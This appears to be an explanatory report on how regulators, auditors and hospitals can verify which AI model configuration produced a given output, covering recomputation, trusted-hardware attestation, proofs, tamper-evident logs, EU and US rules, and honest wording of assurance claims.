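An independent auditor doesn't make up for weak records. Ghanem and Al-Bander model a regulator-appointed auditor who shares no software with the company but reads only the company's own logs. In their model, the auditor finds at least 86% of two kinds of fault that appear in those logs, but no cases where an operator has rewritten the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's numbers instead of measuring them, and the auditor finds no rewritten logs because they assume that rewriting leaves no trace. That assumption is realistic for a log the company can edit.

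If the company insists on using its own servers, the regulator has to rely mainly on recomputation. If the weights can't leave the company either, the regulator needs proofs or an auditor who can recompute responses on site with trusted equipment. If the company updates its model every week, each version needs its own digest and a decision about whether to repeat the safety tests. A regulator with hundreds of providers to watch could begin with behavioural fingerprints and reserve the more demanding checks for providers whose fingerprints look wrong.

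### Two parties dispute one response

In the blood thinner case, the patient's family and the hospital disagree about which configuration produced the summary of 19 March. They don't need to know what the server was doing during the rest of the month. The weights are public and an expert for both sides is allowed to read the notes, so recomputation is the best choice.

The expert downloads the weights from the developer, checks that the archived prompt and settings match the root of 2 March, and compares the draft with what each suspected configuration would have written. If all of them would have written "continue", the approved configuration would have made the same mistake.

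The seed makes this comparison much stronger. Without it, the expert can still calculate how likely each configuration was to write "continue" at that point. If the probability is 0.5% for the approved prompt and 60% for the shortened one, the word favours the shortened prompt by 120 to 1. That is strong evidence, but a 0.5% event will happen now and then in a hospital that writes 2,000 letters a day.

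The expert should also check what the model received. For each application, the grant evaluation design records separate digests of the submitted file, the cleaned-up text, the complete input to the model and its output, along with a software measurement and an outside timestamp. Comparing the file with the cleaned-up text shows whether anything was lost. In the hospital, a faulty connection to the patient records might have dropped the line that said the blood thinner had been stopped. The approved configuration would then have written a wrong letter from incomplete notes, and every check of the configuration would have passed. The grant design also records the human decision separately from the model's output, and the hospital should likewise keep the model's draft separate from the letter the physician signed.

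If the weights were secret, the family would need a signed response from a TEE outside the operator's control, a zero-knowledge proof, or an auditor with access to the model. If the hospital had kept neither the request nor the draft, no technology bought in May could replace them, and the parties would have to rely on ordinary logs and witnesses.

### Attested serving with random checks

An operator can sign every response inside a TEE and let a verifier recompute a random sample, or demand proofs for the sample if the weights are secret. Each part covers some failures of the other:

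| What goes wrong | What still works |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the attestation key and forges signatures | The sample exposes widespread substitution, but will probably miss a single letter |
| A bug in the approved software changes which tokens it picks | The sample exposes frequent errors if the verifier uses separate software |
| The operator learns in advance which responses the verifier will check | The signatures still cover every response |
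| The comparison is too loose to notice a 4-bit copy | The signed digest of the weights identifies the copy |

Sampling would miss a forged signature on a single letter outside the sample, so the operator should also keep enough data for someone to recompute or prove any response on request.

It would be a mistake to simply multiply the two failure rates. Suppose each part misses a certain kind of cheating 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it 0.25% of the time. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for two reviewers whose failures are related, and it applies equally to two checks:

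P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each check's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives about 2.6%, about ten times the figure for independent checks. Correlation is likely if the operator owns the TEE and also supplies the list from which the verifier draws the sample. An independent host, receipts collected from customers, and the verifier's own hardware and software would reduce the correlation.

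Ansari cites Chan and colleagues, who combine proofs with TEEs to spread the work of verification. Ansari rates inference in TEEs as "near-term", meaning two to three years of further integration, and puts both per-response certificates and zero-knowledge proofs five to ten years away. That estimate for proofs is reasonable for proving every reply from a large commercial service, but too pessimistic for occasional disputes over a model like the hospital's, which Sable can already prove for a few cents per letter.

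### What the EU and US rules ask for

The EU AI Act's record-keeping rules don't require proof that an output came from a stated configuration. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use, and notice a "substantial modification". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act defines this as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

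Dated configuration digests would help an operator show when such a change happened, but Article 12 doesn't require them. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that it doesn't require logs that reveal tampering either. Logs commonly include the model version, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026). On its own, that entry is only the name that the operator's software recorded.

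Most of these duties don't apply yet. Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review lists the categories). For high-risk AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives a start date of 2 August 2028. Whether the hospital's drafting tool is high-risk would depend on its intended purpose, especially whether it counts as a medical device.

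In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, on an earlier version of the guidance).

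Brown and Szewczyk's outline also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application, but it doesn't mention proof of which version produced a given output. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. A manufacturer could still add a digest for each version it releases under the plan, so a hospital could check whether its installed version is one of them.

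An operator that wants to offer more evidence than the law requires has no standard format to follow. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reports that neither the research on trusted hardware nor regulatory guidance specifies one. It suggests that a regulated operator may have to show which model, software, tool rules and hardware processed the data, which steps stayed inside the protected environment, and whether any of the evidence was out of date. Until a standard exists, two vendors can both advertise "attested AI" and provide records that nobody can compare. The hospital and its regulator should agree on which fields the evidence must include before the service opens.

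### Signatures that must last ten years

Under the EU AI Act, providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), but technical documentation for ten years (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*). A patient who sues after two years might therefore find a full description of the approved system but no log of the request. The hospital should keep its receipts for as long as someone could bring a claim.

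Over such periods the signatures themselves can become unsafe. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a secret key from the matching public key for the signature schemes in common use today. Someone could copy the hospital's records now, wait for such a machine, and then sign a false record dated 19 March. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, calls this "harvest-now, forge-later" and notes that regulated organisations may have to keep audit logs for 10 to 30 years. Kao, who works for a company that builds such logs, considers three remedies:

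- Sign each new record with both a current scheme and a quantum-resistant one. A forger would have to break both, but this does nothing for older records.
- Sign old records again with a quantum-resistant key. This has to happen while the old signatures are still trustworthy, and the verifier has to trust whoever checked them.
- Put many old records in a Merkle tree and protect only its root. One new signature or timestamp then covers the whole batch.

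The third remedy suits the hospital, which can already combine each day's receipts in a tree. It should ask for a quantum-resistant timestamp on the root, or renew the timestamps before the current scheme becomes unsafe. The timestamps also help if someone copies a TEE's key in 2030, because a quote forged then would be missing from the 19 March tree.

Storage is not an obstacle. Kao's basic record has eight 32-byte digests and a 64-byte signature, 320 bytes in total. At 2,000 letters a day, ten years of records would take about 2.3 gigabytes, plus the requests and drafts. Proofs are far larger, but the hospital can wait to generate one until someone asks for it.

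To check a TEE quote from this March, a future expert will need the chip maker's certificates and the list of firmware versions that were acceptable at the time, as well as a valid signature. To repeat the computation, they will need the weights, the serving software and possibly the same type of GPU, which may be hard to find in ten years. An integer model would remove the need for matching hardware.

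### Wording an assurance statement

The hospital's document of 2 March rests on a local measurement. The left column below shows the kinds of claims that organisations are tempted to make from such a measurement. The right column, read from top to bottom, forms a statement that the evidence supports, provided the hospital had its root timestamped.

| Overclaim | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| "Our AI model is cryptographically verified." | "On 2 March, software run by the hospital computed digests of the parts listed in the annex, as stored on the main discharge server." |
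| "Our records are tamper-proof." | "An independent service timestamped the combined digest on the same day, so a later change to the record would be detectable." |
| "The whole service is covered." | "The measurement excludes the backup server and the contents of the vendor's filter." |
| "Nothing has changed since approval." | "It describes the main server at the time of measurement and does not show what ran afterwards." |
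| "Every summary comes from the approved model." | "It does not link any individual summary to this configuration." |
| "Patients can rely on the results." | "It is not evidence that the summaries are accurate. A physician must check each one." |
| "No trust required." | "Readers rely on the hospital's staff and software for the accuracy of the digests." |

With stronger evidence, the hospital can replace some of these sentences. For a response signed in an independent data centre, the hospital could write: "Software with the measurement given in the annex signed this draft. The annex lists the weights, prompt and settings that this software uses. This conclusion relies on the processor and GPU makers, on the data centre's confirmation that it holds the machine, and on the published review of the software."
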